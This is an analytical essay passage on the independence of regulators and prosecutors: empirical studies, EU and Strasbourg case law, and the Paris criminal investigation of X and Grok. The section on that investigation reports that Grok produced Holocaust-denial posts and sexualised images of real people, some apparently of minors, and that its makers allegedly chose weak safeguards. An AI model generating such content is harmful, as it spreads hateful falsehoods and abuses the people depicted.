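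Hanretty and Koop also asked what it would take to make the Greek financial regulator as independent in practice as BaFin, which scored 2.25 points higher on their scale. They estimated that going from the weakest statute in the sample to the strongest would add only about one point, so Greece would also have to become as law-abiding as Norway.

For a company estimating whether a minister can stop its case, then, the country's general respect for law is better evidence than the agency's statute. But a legislature can rewrite the statute in a year, which is too little time to do much about the rule of law. Politicians may also take back influence later. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni and Thatcher, 2022) describes how national politicians in Europe gave regulators significant powers over markets such as communications and energy, and then politicised those regulators.

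### Whether independent authorities do better work

In *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2018), Koop and Hanretty asked whether formal independence improves enforcement. They studied competition authorities in 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014, 315 agency-years in all. They measured quality by the star rating that *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication, gives each authority every year. The rating combines its editors' judgement with a survey of people who deal with the authorities, mostly lawyers and economists.

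A competition authority with average characteristics had a 20% chance of getting four stars or more. Raising its formal independence from average to the top fifth increased that chance to just over 40%. Adding 100 staff had a smaller effect, even though half the observations came from authorities with fewer than 100 people working on competition. The estimates control for staff numbers, legal powers, experience, EU membership and the general effectiveness of the country's government.

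Individual authorities often depart from this pattern. Germany's cartel office has one of the lower scores for formal independence, yet its rating rose from four stars to five during the period. Mexico's authority had the highest formal score after 2013 but was rated three stars. Changes within a country are more informative because much else stays the same, but they are also inconsistent. Greece strengthened its authority's independence in 2012, and the rating rose from two and a half stars to three, and later to three and a half. In the Netherlands, the formal score rose in 2013 but the rating fell from four stars to three and a half. The Dutch government merged the authority with two other regulators that year, so independence was not the only thing that changed.

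The star ratings also partly reflect independence itself. *Global Competition Review* gives credit for pursuing politically sensitive cases, including those against former state-owned companies and government-sponsored distortions, so an authority whose minister discourages such cases will lose stars. This makes the link between the ratings and formal independence less surprising, but the link still suggests that authorities with legal protection are more willing to take on cases that annoy governments.

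Koop and Hanretty left out authorities inside ministries, such as the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice, so they compared more independent agencies with less independent ones. Their result cannot be used to estimate how much a government would gain by taking enforcement away from a ministry, or how much the EU would gain by taking it away from the Commission.

They also found that duties to report to politicians, or to have politicians approve plans and budgets, were associated with lower ratings. Moving an authority to the top fifth for such duties cut its chance of four stars from 20% to about 12%, although the effect was not significant in every version of the analysis. One explanation they give is that an authority may anticipate what the politicians reading its reports want. If so, a parliament that frees an enforcer from instructions but demands frequent reports may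 still expose it to political influence.

Unlike the OECD study, Ma (2010), in *Competition authority independence, antitrust effectiveness, and institutions*, found that effective antitrust enforcement was associated with independence in practice but not with independence in law. Ma also found that a country's institutions affect antitrust mainly through the authority's practical independence, which fits Hanretty and Koop's result on the rule of law. Ma and the OECD study may both be right, because a stronger statute may help in countries that generally obey their own statutes, as most OECD members do.

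Findings from other sectors are just as mixed. According to Bruegel's summary of a 2022 review by Koop and Jordana, studies of utilities and financial services tended to find either a significant benefit from independence or no significant effect. Jacint Jordana and Guillermo Rosas compared banking regulators in 81 countries and concluded that the benefits of independence depend largely on the country's political context. The evidence leans towards a positive effect, but it doesn't justify much confidence that a given reform will produce one.

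### Political influence on individual cases

Average ratings give little information about what happens to a particular company, but research on American mergers gives more. Bruegel cites work by Fidrmuc and co-authors (2018), who found that the more a company had lobbied before announcing an acquisition, the less likely the authorities were to challenge or block it. Lobbying could have influenced the authorities, but companies that can afford a large lobbying operation can also afford good lawyers, who steer them away from mergers the authorities would block.

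Mehta and co-authors (2020) found relatively favourable antitrust outcomes for mergers in the districts of powerful members of Congress who sat on the committees overseeing antitrust. Good legal advice is a harder explanation to sustain here, since a company does not usually choose who represents its district or which committees that member joins.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which shares merger review with the Justice Department, has one of the higher scores for formal independence in Koop and Hanretty's data and was rated at four and a half to five stars. A strong statute and an excellent reputation evidently do not keep politics out of every case. The pressure in this research came from legislators, and a ban on ministerial instructions does not protect against them.

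Lambert's study of banks that lobby their regulators found, like the other two studies, that political influence made enforcement more lenient. A foreign company can lobby too, but it often has fewer employees in the country and fewer local politicians who care about them. It may suspect, with some reason, that the leniency goes to its domestic competitors. The studies do not test this, because none compares foreign companies with domestic ones.

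### Whether companies notice

The star ratings are some evidence that outsiders notice, since the lawyers who fill in the survey also advise companies. Business executives seem to judge authorities differently. Koop and Hanretty compared the stars with a World Economic Forum survey in which executives rate the effectiveness of their country's anti-monopoly policy, and found a correlation of only 0.38. They suspected that executives may prefer a lenient authority. Executives may also know little about authorities elsewhere, so their ratings may partly reflect what they expect of their own country.

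Borrell, García and Jiménez (2022), in *The difficult road to a better competition policy*, used a similar survey to test whether business opinion responds to reform. They examined 24 reforms of competition authorities in 20 countries between 1995 and 2020. For each reform, they compared the change in businesses' rating of competition policy with the change over the same years in 18 countries that had not reformed. One of their methods combines several of those countries into an artificial comparison country whose ratings followed the same path as the reforming country's before the reform.

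Some reforms failed to improve executives' ratings of competition policy, and some were followed by a decline. Borrell and colleagues interpret part of this as politicians taking back control under the name of reform. If they are right, executives can sometimes tell real improvements from reforms in name only. But the executives were asked whether competition policy is effective, not whether ministers stay out of it. Many of the reforms also merged several agencies into one, so a change in the ratings could have been a reaction to the upheaval.

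Guidi (2015), in *The Impact of Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, comes closest to testing what foreign companies believe, by looking at where they invest. He follows the commitment argument that an authority outside the government's control should attract foreign investors, who fear that the government will go easy on national companies that break competition law. Guidi scored the formal independence of competition authorities in 27 EU countries from 1993 to 2009, counting a country with no authority as zero, and compared the scores with inflows of foreign direct investment. He also looked at consumer prices, which stricter enforcement should lower.

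Formal independence had no significant effect on either. For investment, the estimate was positive but smaller than its standard error (0.060 against 0.082). This doesn't prove that investors ignore independence, because the data may have been too noisy to reveal a modest effect. None of the economic factors Guidi included, such as growth or interest rates, predicted foreign investment either. The Commission can also enforce competition law in every member state, which gives investors some protection even where the national authority is weak.

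Bruegel cites Guidi as confirming Ma's finding that independence matters only when it is real. But Guidi measured only formal independence and merely suggested that investors might pay more attention to how an authority behaves. None of these studies shows that foreign companies respond to how independent a regulator is in practice.

Borrell and colleagues mention a later study that did find a link between competition enforcement and foreign investment. Mariotti and Marzano (2021) covered 63 countries from 1980 to 2017 and found that effective enforcement attracted investors, but only in countries that combined low trust with good regulatory institutions. This makes some sense, because a company that already trusts a country has less need for a strong authority to reassure it. The finding also suggests that insulating an enforcer would increase credibility most where foreigners are suspicious,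 provided that the rest of the regulatory system works.

Investment is an indirect measure of how a company will treat an investigator. An American AI developer may open an office in Paris because it wants French engineers and customers, even if it believes the French authorities are thoroughly political. In Guidi's data, that investment would count as a sign of confidence, but the company might still fight every request for documents.

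## When is a prosecutor independent? The European case law

A statute is an unreliable guide to how an enforcer behaves, but European judges have had to decide what one country may conclude from another's statute. In most of these cases, prosecutors in one EU country wanted another to arrest and hand over a suspect.

### Why the judges had to decide

With a European arrest warrant, one EU country asks another to arrest someone and surrender them for trial or to serve a sentence. The framework decision, the EU law that created the warrant in 2002, replaced traditional extradition between member states. A court that receives a valid warrant must execute it unless an exception on a closed list applies. It does so on trust, without examining the case again.

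In return, the framework decision requires a "judicial authority" to issue the warrant. Member states may choose which of their authorities does this, but the term must mean the same everywhere in the EU, according to the Court of Justice (CJEU) press release *German public prosecutor's offices do not provide a sufficient guarantee of independence* (2019). Otherwise a government could let its interior minister issue warrants, and the other countries would have to make the arrests.

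The case law is the closest precedent for how far one country must accept another's enforcer. A judge in Dublin who receives a warrant from a prosecutor in Lübeck knows about as much about that prosecutor's independence as a Californian company knows about a prosecutor investigating it in Europe. Both can look up who has power over the prosecutor, but they can't find out what the prosecutor is told in private. The Irish judge, however, has a legal duty to trust a foreign authority that qualifies. The American government has no such duty towards a European prosecutor, and the judgments don't bind it, though they may persuade it.

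The Court began with the easy cases, which Eurojust (2020), the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, summarises. In November 2016, the Court refused to recognise warrants from a Swedish police service and Lithuania's justice ministry because both belonged to the executive. The ministry had acted at a court's request to enforce a court's sentence, but it made the final decision to issue the warrant. On the same day, the Court accepted an arrest warrant that Hungarian police had drawn up and a prosecutor had confirmed, because prosecutors help to administer criminal justice. The Court had not yet considered prosecutors who answer to a minister.

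### Germany fails and Lithuania passes

The joined cases OG and PI raised that problem. Prosecutors in Lübeck wanted Ireland to surrender a Lithuanian man, OG, for murder and grievous bodily injury. Prosecutors in Zwickau wanted a Romanian man, PI, for organised or armed robbery. Both men argued that German prosecutors were not a judicial authority because they belonged to a hierarchy headed by a justice minister.

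The Court set two requirements. The authority must take part in administering criminal justice, which German prosecutors do. It must also act independently, so that the decision to issue the warrant is "beyond doubt" its own and not the executive's. German prosecutors failed the second requirement because, under sections 146 and 147 of the Courts Constitution Act, they must follow official instructions and the justice minister of their federal state, or Land, can direct them.

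Germany had a respectable defence. A judge had to approve the national arrest warrant before a prosecutor could issue a European one. Prosecutors had a duty to look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt, and could not lose their jobs merely for disobeying an instruction. Ministers very rarely used their power to instruct prosecutors, and no minister had used it against OG or PI.

The Court found these safeguards insufficient. Fair Trials' *Who qualifies as a 'judicial authority'*, a briefing from a group that campaigns on defendants' rights, explains why. German law did not specify when a minister could give an instruction, so a lawful instruction could still influence a prosecutor's discretion, and the minister might give it orally. A government that had chosen not to use the power could also change its mind. It therefore did not matter that no minister had given an instruction in these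 two cases.

Germany issued over 3,700 warrants a year in 2017 and 2018, according to *Spotlight CJEU*, a report in the European criminal law journal eucrim. Prosecutors had issued the vast majority of them, and eucrim concluded that, as a result, the authorities would have to issue them all again.

On the same day, 27 May 2019, the Court decided the case of PF, a Lithuanian wanted by his country's prosecutor general for armed robbery. The Court accepted the prosecutor general as a judicial authority because Lithuania's constitution protects prosecutors from outside influence, including the government's. In 2016 it had refused to accept Lithuania's justice ministry as one. The Court left the Irish judges to determine whether a Lithuanian court could review the decision to issue the warrant, including its proportionality.

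### Austria passes with a judge's help

In Austria, as in Germany, a justice minister can instruct prosecutors in individual cases. When Vienna's prosecutors asked Germany to surrender a man known as NJ for four thefts, a Berlin court doubted whether it could accept their arrest warrant. The Court of Justice ruled in October 2019 that it could.

In Austria, a prosecutor's warrant has no legal effect until a court endorses it. According to Wahl (2020), in *CJEU*, the court must review every warrant independently, without waiting for a complaint, and have access to the whole criminal file, including any instructions from the executive. It must decide for itself whether the warrant meets the legal conditions and is proportionate. Under Austrian law, the judge can also order further investigation, so the prosecutor does not control what the judge knows.

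The Court found that the Austrian warrant, in its final form, was the decision of someone independent, although it did not find the prosecutors themselves independent. Germany had also pointed to judicial review, but a suspect there could challenge the European warrant only after the prosecutor had issued it. Eurojust records the Court's view that this remedy was not enough, because German law still allowed the minister to instruct the prosecutor.

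### France passes despite the hierarchy

In December 2019, the Court considered the cases of two suspects wanted by French prosecutors. JR had been arrested in Luxembourg over acts linked to a criminal organisation, and YC in the Netherlands over an armed robbery. Judges in those countries had noted that French prosecutors must obey their superiors and that the justice minister can send them general instructions on criminal policy.

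Neither fact meant that the prosecutors lacked independence. The test is whether the law protects prosecutors from any risk of executive instructions "in a specific case" (CJEU press release, *The Court finds that the French, Swedish and Belgian public prosecutor's offices*, 2019). For this purpose, a superior who is also a prosecutor is not part of the executive, and general policy leaves the individual decision to the prosecutor. The French system also gave suspects enough judicial protection, because a court could review whether the warrant was proportionate, either around the time it was issued or later.

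The Court did not follow its adviser, Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona, who had argued that an independent authority takes no orders at all, even general ones, and that French prosecutors should therefore fail the test. eucrim's *Spotlight CJEU Clarifies its Case Law on Concept of "Judicial Authority"*, the source for this account, suggests that the judges may have been trying to limit the damage from their German ruling. That is plausible, since the stricter view would have put at risk the warrants of any country whose ministers set prosecution policy. But the Court's distinction is also defensible, because a prosecutor instructed to take robbery seriously still has very little guidance on whether to pursue YC.

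The distinction between general and individual instructions is less clear where an industry has only a few large companies. If a minister told every prosecutor to prioritise offences committed with the most widely used chatbots, the instruction would be general in form, but everyone would know which companies it was aimed at.

### What the French justice minister can still do

French prosecutors belong to the same profession as judges, but a 1958 ordinance on their status places them under the control of their superiors and the authority of the justice minister. The minister could order a prosecution in an individual case, through a written order placed in the case file, until a law of 25 July 2013 abolished this power. Article 30 of the Code of Criminal Procedure now forbids the minister to give prosecutors any instructions in individual cases but allows general instructions on criminal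 policy. If JR and YC had come before the Court under the earlier law, France would probably have failed the independence test, as Germany did.

The chain of command inside the prosecution service remains. The prosecutor general at each court of appeal can order local prosecutors to bring a case, again in writing and on the file. In court, prosecutors may say what they like, even if it contradicts the written submissions a superior required.

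Under Article 35 of the Code, prosecutors general also still report to the minister on individual cases, either on their own initiative or when the minister asks. A 2014 ministry circular sets the criteria for which cases to report, including the seriousness of the offence, who is involved and the likely press coverage. An investigation of a famous foreign technology company would almost certainly meet these criteria.

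When prosecutors report to a minister, they give the minister knowledge that could be misused, even if the minister gives them no instructions. In 2019, the special court that tries French ministers convicted a former justice minister, Jean-Jacques Urvoas, of breaching professional secrecy. He had passed information about an investigation to the member of parliament whom it concerned.

The minister also has considerable influence over prosecutors' careers. Prosecutors get their posts on the minister's proposal, after an opinion from the High Council for the Judiciary. The minister may legally ignore that opinion, although in practice ministers have long followed negative ones. Judges cannot be appointed without the Council's agreement. The Council also disciplines judges, but for prosecutors it only gives an opinion and the minister decides the penalty.

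Reformers have tried to turn the practice into law. In 2016 both houses of parliament approved a constitutional amendment that would have required the Council's agreement to appoint prosecutors. President Hollande never called the joint session of parliament needed to complete it, and government proposals in 2018 and 2019 also stalled.

French prosecutors are therefore protected from instructions but not from a minister's influence on their promotion. The Court's reasoning in JR and YC, as Eurojust summarises it, deals with instructions and the hierarchy and does not discuss careers. Researchers who measure the independence of regulators would count appointments and discipline, and would score France lower than the Court's finding of independence suggests. The Paris prosecutors investigating X and Grok are in the same legal position.

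### The same prosecutor, a different decision

A prosecutor who fails the test for arrest warrants may still be able to demand evidence from abroad. Prosecutors in participating EU countries can use a European Investigation Order to have another country search an office or obtain bank records. In 2020 the Court accepted an order from Hamburg's prosecutors for Austrian banking information in a fraud case, although German ministers could still instruct them.

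Eurojust's *Case-law by the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2025) gives several reasons for the different result. The directive on investigation orders names prosecutors among the authorities that may issue them, while the framework decision on arrest warrants refers only to a "judicial authority". The receiving country also has more ways to protect people, since it can require approval from one of its own courts, use a less intrusive measure that would produce the same evidence, or refuse an order that would violate fundamental rights. Finally, collecting evidence, however intrusive, does not normally deprive anyone of liberty.

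The exception applies only to prosecutors, not to other bodies with the same powers. In 2023 the Court held that a German tax office needed a judge or prosecutor to validate such an order because the office was part of the executive. This was so even though German law gave the office a prosecutor's powers in tax cases.

Evidence orders are likely to matter more to an AI company than arrest warrants, because its logs and emails may be in one country and the investigation in another. A company that defeats a German arrest warrant for one of its managers would have no comparable argument against a request for its bank records.

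Some evidence, however, needs more protection than a prosecutor can give. Prokuratuur (2021) concerned a woman known as H.K., whom an Estonian court had convicted of theft, of using another person's bank card and of violence against people involved in court proceedings. The court relied partly on telephone data showing whom she had contacted and where she had been. Estonian prosecutors could authorise investigators' access to such data, and the country's supreme court asked whether they were independent enough to do so.

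Estonian prosecutors were not independent enough to authorise access to the data because they also directed the investigation and brought the prosecution, not because of the justice ministry. According to the CJEU judgment, Estonian law required them to act independently and made them subject only to the law. But *Access, for purposes in the criminal field, to a set of traffic* (CJEU, 2021) requires whoever authorises access to be a third party who has no part in the investigation and is neutral between the two sides. A prosecutor who wants the data to build a case meets neither condition. France's highest criminal court reached the same conclusion about French prosecutors in July 2022.

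The EU has since written a similar division into its rules on electronic evidence, which took effect in August 2026. A prosecutor may order a service provider in another member state to hand over a subscriber's details, but a judge must issue or approve an order for message content or most traffic data.

### The human rights court and French prosecutors

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU institution, applies the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 5(3) of the Convention requires the authorities to bring anyone they arrest promptly before "a judge or other officer" with judicial power. France had argued that its prosecutors could be such officers.

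The argument first arose after the French navy seized the Winner, a Cambodian-registered ship suspected of carrying drugs, in 2002. The navy confined the crew on board for 13 days until the ship reached Brest. In Medvedyev and Others v France (March 2010), the court's Grand Chamber held that the officer who reviews an arrest must be independent of both the executive and the parties, and so cannot later act for the prosecution. It did not expressly rule on the status of French prosecutors, and it found no breach of Article 5(3) because the crew saw investigating judges within hours of landing.

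Moulin v France, decided in November 2010, applied the principle to French prosecutors. France Moulin, a lawyer in Toulouse, spent five days in detention before she saw an investigating judge. A deputy prosecutor had seen her earlier and extended her detention. The court held that this did not satisfy Article 5(3), because French prosecutors lacked the necessary independence from the executive. It also held that, as a party to criminal proceedings, they could not be neutral about a person they might prosecute. In December 2010, France's highest criminal court accepted that a prosecutor was not a judicial authority for the purposes of Article 5(3).

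Nine years later, the Court of Justice held that a French prosecutor was a judicial authority for the purposes of an arrest warrant. The 2013 ban on ministerial instructions is only part of the explanation. Even if the ban had removed every doubt about the minister's influence, a French prosecutor would still fail the Strasbourg test simply because the prosecutor is the suspect's opponent.

The rest of the explanation is that the two courts were considering different tasks. An arrest warrant begins a procedure in which judges in two countries can check the prosecutor's work, so the prosecutor may be a party to the case as long as politicians do not decide whether to issue it. Reviewing a detention or a request for somebody's telephone data is itself a check, so the person who does it has to be independent of both the prosecution and the government.

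| Decision | Must a prosecutor be free from ministerial instructions to take it? | May the prosecutor running the case take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a European arrest warrant | Yes, unless a court reviews and endorses each warrant | Yes, if judicial review is available |
| Request evidence such as bank records from another EU country | No | Yes, if the prosecutor could order the measure at home |
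| Authorise access to revealing telephone data | Yes | No |
| Review a suspect's detention after arrest | Yes | No |

A company that cites Moulin to argue that a prosecutor is not independent may therefore be right about detention but wrong about the investigation, because no European court has required a prosecutor to be neutral before opening a case.

### Exposure to instruction and the judicial cure

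For arrest warrants, the Court of Justice looks at whether the law lets the executive direct the decision in a specific case, and does not require proof that the executive has done so. The hypothetical Country B, whose ministers do not use their power over inspectors, would therefore fail. A court can remedy this exposure to executive direction, but only if it examines every decision with the full file and substitutes its own judgement.

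Judicial endorsement protects against only one kind of ministerial interference. If an Austrian minister orders a prosecutor to seek an unjustified warrant, the judge can refuse to endorse it, but if the minister orders the prosecutor not to seek a warrant, the judge has nothing to review. The Court, like suspects, was mainly concerned with unjustified warrants. A foreign government that threatens tariffs to rescue one of its companies hopes the minister will hold the prosecutor back. Germany had told the Court that its ministers could influence a decision to issue a warrant or, in some cases, not to issue one.

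Austrian-style court review therefore protects a company from a politically motivated case, but does little to stop politicians from ending a case they want dropped. A ban on instructions to prosecutors, such as the French one, addresses both problems.

Other countries have arrangements in between, according to their replies to Eurojust's *Questionnaire on the Impact of the CJEU Judgments* (2019). Belgium's minister can order prosecutors to open a case about certain facts, but not against a particular person, and cannot tell them how to investigate. Denmark's minister can give instructions in a specific case, but only in writing and with reasons. The president of the parliament must be told, and the suspect can read the instruction in the case file.

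The Danish rule resembles Majone's proposal that politicians should be able to overrule an agency only if their interference is obvious. It addresses the Court's concern about oral instructions, but not the basic objection that the minister can give instructions at all. Denmark told Eurojust that it was still considering its position, so eucrim may have been premature in suggesting that only Germany was affected.

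### Does the rule punish honest systems?

Many German lawyers thought the ruling was unfair. Glaser and Hartmann, in *CJEU*, a 2022 article in the German Law Journal, argue that German law left ministers practically no room to exert undue influence. Prosecutors must pursue offences regardless of political considerations and are not bound by instructions to break the law. eucrim adds that, according to the German government, no German ministry had ever told a prosecutor to issue or not to issue a European arrest warrant. It thought the Court had "overshot the mark" and should have looked at how each case had actually been handled.

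This objection is stronger because regulators' statutes are only weakly related to how the regulators behave, so a test based on legal rules will fail some honest authorities and pass some obedient ones.

The best reply is that the Irish judge cannot carry out the examination proposed in eucrim. Glaser and Hartmann concede that most defendants would probably never detect an instruction, because German law does not strictly require anyone to document it. A test of actual interference would reward governments that hide it well. It would also require judges in one country to investigate ministers in another, in thousands of cases a year, under a system meant to rely on trust.

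The Court allows evidence of what happens in practice, but sets a high bar. In a 2018 case about political control of Polish courts, it held that a judge could refuse a warrant only if the issuing country's courts had serious general problems with independence and there was a real risk that the person sought would not get a fair trial. General suspicion of a government is not enough, and the same caution should apply when a company argues that a prosecutor must be political because the president is.

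The judgment also disrupted Germany less than people first feared. Within about two weeks, Germany had told Eurojust that its courts would issue European arrest warrants from then on. The warrants that prosecutors had already issued needed replacing, but prosecutors kept their other work and ministers could still instruct them.

Germany could instead have abolished a power that its ministers said they hardly ever used. Some governments keep such powers for the good reason that a minister who can correct a prosecutor's serious mistake can also answer to parliament for it. But that reason assumes the minister might one day use the power, and a foreign judge or company is entitled to assume the same.

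## The Paris investigation of X and Grok

Since 2013, French law has forbidden the justice minister to give prosecutors instructions in individual cases. The Paris investigation of X, Elon Musk's social network, should show whether that protection is enough to make foreigners accept a case as legal rather than political. Grok is the chatbot that Musk's AI company, xAI, built into X. X, xAI and the American government have all called the investigation political, but few of their reasons concern who can instruct the prosecutor.

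### How the case grew

The cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office received two complaints about X on 12 January 2025. One came from Eric Bothorel, a member of the National Assembly from President Macron's party. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) lists his objections, including a narrower range of opinions on the site, unexplained changes to its algorithm, and Musk's personal interventions in running it. The other complaint came from a cybersecurity director in the French public administration, who described a surge of hateful posts after a major change to the algorithm.

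Both complainants suspected foreign interference in French politics, and the prosecutors treated the matter as possible computer crime. The Paris prosecutor's office first made its own checks, with contributions from French researchers and public institutions (Parquet de Paris, 2025). On 9 July 2025 it asked the gendarmerie to investigate X and the people behind it for tampering with a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data, both as an "organised gang".

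The case then grew much larger because of Grok. In November 2025 prosecutors began looking at its French-language posts about Auschwitz, one of which claimed that the gas chambers were for "disinfection". Holocaust denial is a crime in France. Around the new year, users were having Grok edit photographs to undress the people in them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them apparently of minors, according to Turki's *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (2026). On 2 January 2026 Bothorel and another member of parliament, Arthur Delaporte, reported the images to the prosecutors. The prosecutors added them to the existing investigation, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*.

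On 3 February 2026 the gendarmerie searched X's Paris offices, with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. The prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, and called employees as witnesses that week. Parquet de Paris (2026) described its approach as constructive "at this stage", and said the interviews would let the two executives explain how they planned to comply with French law.

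Neither Musk nor Yaccarino appeared for interview, and prosecutors acknowledged that neither was obliged to (Bernama, *France opens judicial probe into Musk and X after interview no-show*, 2026). Musk's absence is therefore weak evidence of contempt for the investigation, since a defence lawyer could easily have advised him not to attend even if everyone agreed the case was free of politics.

On 6 May the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. Their announcement, Parquet de Paris (2026), lists nine groups of offences, including complicity in possessing child sexual abuse images, distributing sexual deepfakes, denying crimes against humanity with Grok's help, and violating the secrecy of correspondence. The list still includes the original suspicions about the algorithm and data extraction. The prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino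 and three companies, X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings, under formal investigation. This step resembles a preliminary charge, and the judges can take it by issuing a warrant if the suspects do not appear.

A judge may then investigate for months or years before sending the accused to trial or dropping the case, according to *Elon Musk summoned to France to face criminal charges*, SarkariForms' repost of a Wall Street Journal report. In August, *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) relayed unconfirmed press reports that magistrates wanted to treat X as a co-author of its users' offences rather than as a host. In theory, this could lead to much heavier penalties or even a block on X in France.

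### Why X called the case political

In July 2025, soon after the formal investigation began, X said that the prosecutors were distorting French law "to serve a political agenda and, ultimately, restrict free speech", and that it had used its legal right to refuse their requests for its algorithm and for live data on posts. AFP's *Musk's X calls French foreign interference probe 'politically motivated'* (2025) gives the company's reasons. X commented further after the search in February.

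Very little of this is about structure. The closest thing to a structural claim is Musk's insult that the magistrate in charge is a "marionnette", or puppet, as reported in a podcast transcript from Futura, a French science and technology site. X could have made a respectable structural argument from the justice minister's influence over prosecutors' careers, or from the Moulin judgment, but neither appears in AFP's account of the July statement or in the text of the February one.

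X put more emphasis on how the case began. It named Bothorel and called the accusation of foreign interference "completely false". The complaints from the president's party and a senior official, along with help from public institutions, make it look as if the French state helped start the case, even though a member of parliament is not part of the executive and a prosecutor does not have to act on a complaint. A ban on ministerial instructions does not prevent this impression, because a complaint can lead a prosecutor to act without any instruction.

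X next objected to the subject of the case. A French prosecutor who asks whether an algorithm favours certain political opinions is investigating what Americans generally regard as protected speech. Holocaust denial raises the same conflict, because France punishes it and the United States largely does not. Changing the prosecutor's legal status would not resolve this disagreement about what the law should forbid.

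The free-speech objection is much weaker for the sexual images. After the search Sarah Rogers, an American under secretary of state, warned that criminalising platforms for what their users post could end up "unmaking the internet", according to The European Conservative's *Police Raid on X Paris Offices*. But xAI's own model made the Grok images, even though users asked for them. In November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X Corp and SpaceX, which had bought xAI that February, over the images. They accuse Grok's makers of choosing weak safeguards to attract users to a lagging product, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes générés* (2026), a summary of a Wired report. Both attorneys general are elected, which puts them much closer to politics than a Paris prosecutor.

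The prosecutors' conduct has drawn the most objections. In July 2025 X said that the authorities had chosen two biased experts, David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi, to examine its algorithm, and that both had been involved in a project to help people leave X. If true, this would be a serious complaint about impartiality. But Panahi threatened legal action against X and told Reuters that it had named him in error, according to Ars Technica's *Researcher threatens X with lawsuit after falsely linking him to French probe*.

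X also objected to the "organised gang" label, which it said prosecutors usually keep for drug cartels and the mafia, and which allows them to wiretap employees. Prosecutors still applied the label to four of the nine groups of offences in the May announcement.

Cyber Daily's *Paris X office raided by French police, Musk summoned for questioning* (2026) prints much of X's February statement. X called the search "an abusive act of law enforcement theater" because the prosecutors had publicised it widely. It accused them of targeting French staff, who were not the focus of the investigation, to pressure managers in America. It also said they had ignored the treaty procedures that prosecutors worldwide routinely use to obtain evidence from abroad.

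The prosecutors made the complaint about theatre more plausible by announcing on the day of the search that they were leaving X and would communicate through LinkedIn and Instagram. An office has good reason not to depend on a company it is investigating. But the investigation was already a year old, and the timing must have looked to a suspicious reader like a verdict on the company.

### The American refusal

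Later events undercut X's complaint about treaty procedures. France did ask the United States for help, and on 17 April 2026, three days before Musk's interview, the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs refused in a letter. *US Justice Department refuses to assist French probe into Musk's X*, by Sultan for Reuters, relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the letter. In it, the department called the case "politically charged" and accused France of using criminal law to "regulate a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions", contrary to the First Amendment, and of "wrongfully regulating through prosecution" the way a platform runs its business.

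In April, an xAI official thanked the Justice Department for rejecting an effort "by a prosecutor in Paris" to compel Musk and several employees to give interviews. The company had criticised the prosecutors in February for bypassing the official channel, the same channel that the department's refusal closed.

The Paris prosecutors replied the next day that they did not know of the letter. They added that France's constitution protects judicial independence and the separation of powers, and that the absence of X's executives would not stop the investigation. In *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*, Sultan and Hummel also report that Musk shared the news of the refusal with the comment "Indeed, this needs to stop", and that the French justice ministry did not respond to questions.

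The prosecutors answered an accusation that politicians were directing them, but the letter makes no such accusation in the passages Reuters quotes. It objects to what France was prosecuting, and that objection would apply even if the prosecutors were fully independent of ministers. The State Department had gone further in July 2025, when it complained of an "activist French prosecutor" and foreign censorship, according to Arab News' *US denounces French inquiry into social media platform X*. If anything, "activist" describes an official who has too much freedom to act on personal conviction, a problem that more insulation from ministers would make worse.

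The quoted passages also fit the 2025 investigation better than the 2026 one, because they describe a dispute over ideas and opinions and do not mention child abuse images or deepfakes. But the prosecutors' own words give some support to the phrase "regulating through prosecution". In February they said they aimed to ensure that X complied with French law, and in May they said it was important to bring platforms into compliance. Regulators usually talk this way, while prosecutors more often talk about establishing whether somebody committed a crime. Prosecutors who threaten executives with charges to change how a product works can expect questions about who chose that policy.

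The Justice Department's refusal directly deprives the prosecutors of interviews, and perhaps of documents, whereas the tariffs in Bruegel's game work through the executive. A ban on ministerial instructions therefore offers no protection against the refusal. Refusing also harms the United States far less than imposing a tariff would, so it is an easy step to take even against an enforcer that nobody can stop.

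Nineteen days after the date of the refusal letter, the prosecutors asked the judges to take formal steps against Musk. This is some evidence that the prosecutors were independent in practice, but it was not a severe test, because the letter, as quoted, contained no threat beyond the refusal. Nobody outside the two governments knows whether Washington asked French ministers for more in private.

### After the judges took over

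In May the case passed from prosecutors to judges, who depend much less on the justice minister for their careers. A judge now decides whether to drop the case or send it to trial. A French government that wanted to drop it in return for lower tariffs would have struggled to do so before 6 May and would find it harder now. The handover is the closest thing in this case to a test of whether X and Washington cared mainly about insulation from political pressure. If they did, they should have softened their language afterwards.

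On 8 May, Musk replied in French to a post about the new phase, writing that "they" were "faker than a chocolate euro" and adding a homophobic taunt, according to RTHK's *Musk slams 'gayer than a flamingo in neon* (2026). He had called French magistrates "mentally retarded" after the search. X's lawyer did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The State Department's statement and the Justice Department's letter both predate the handover to the judges, so neither is evidence of how the US government views them.

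Musk's reaction is less informative than it looks. The day after the case moved to more independent officials, he learned that prosecutors wanted him personally under formal investigation, which would make most people angrier whoever was in charge. He also talks about politicians in much the same way, so he is probably not adjusting his language to his targets' constitutional positions. Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk says France raid of X office is a 'political attack'* reports that on the day of the search he called Spain's prime minister "a tyrant and traitor" over a proposal to ban social media for under-16s.

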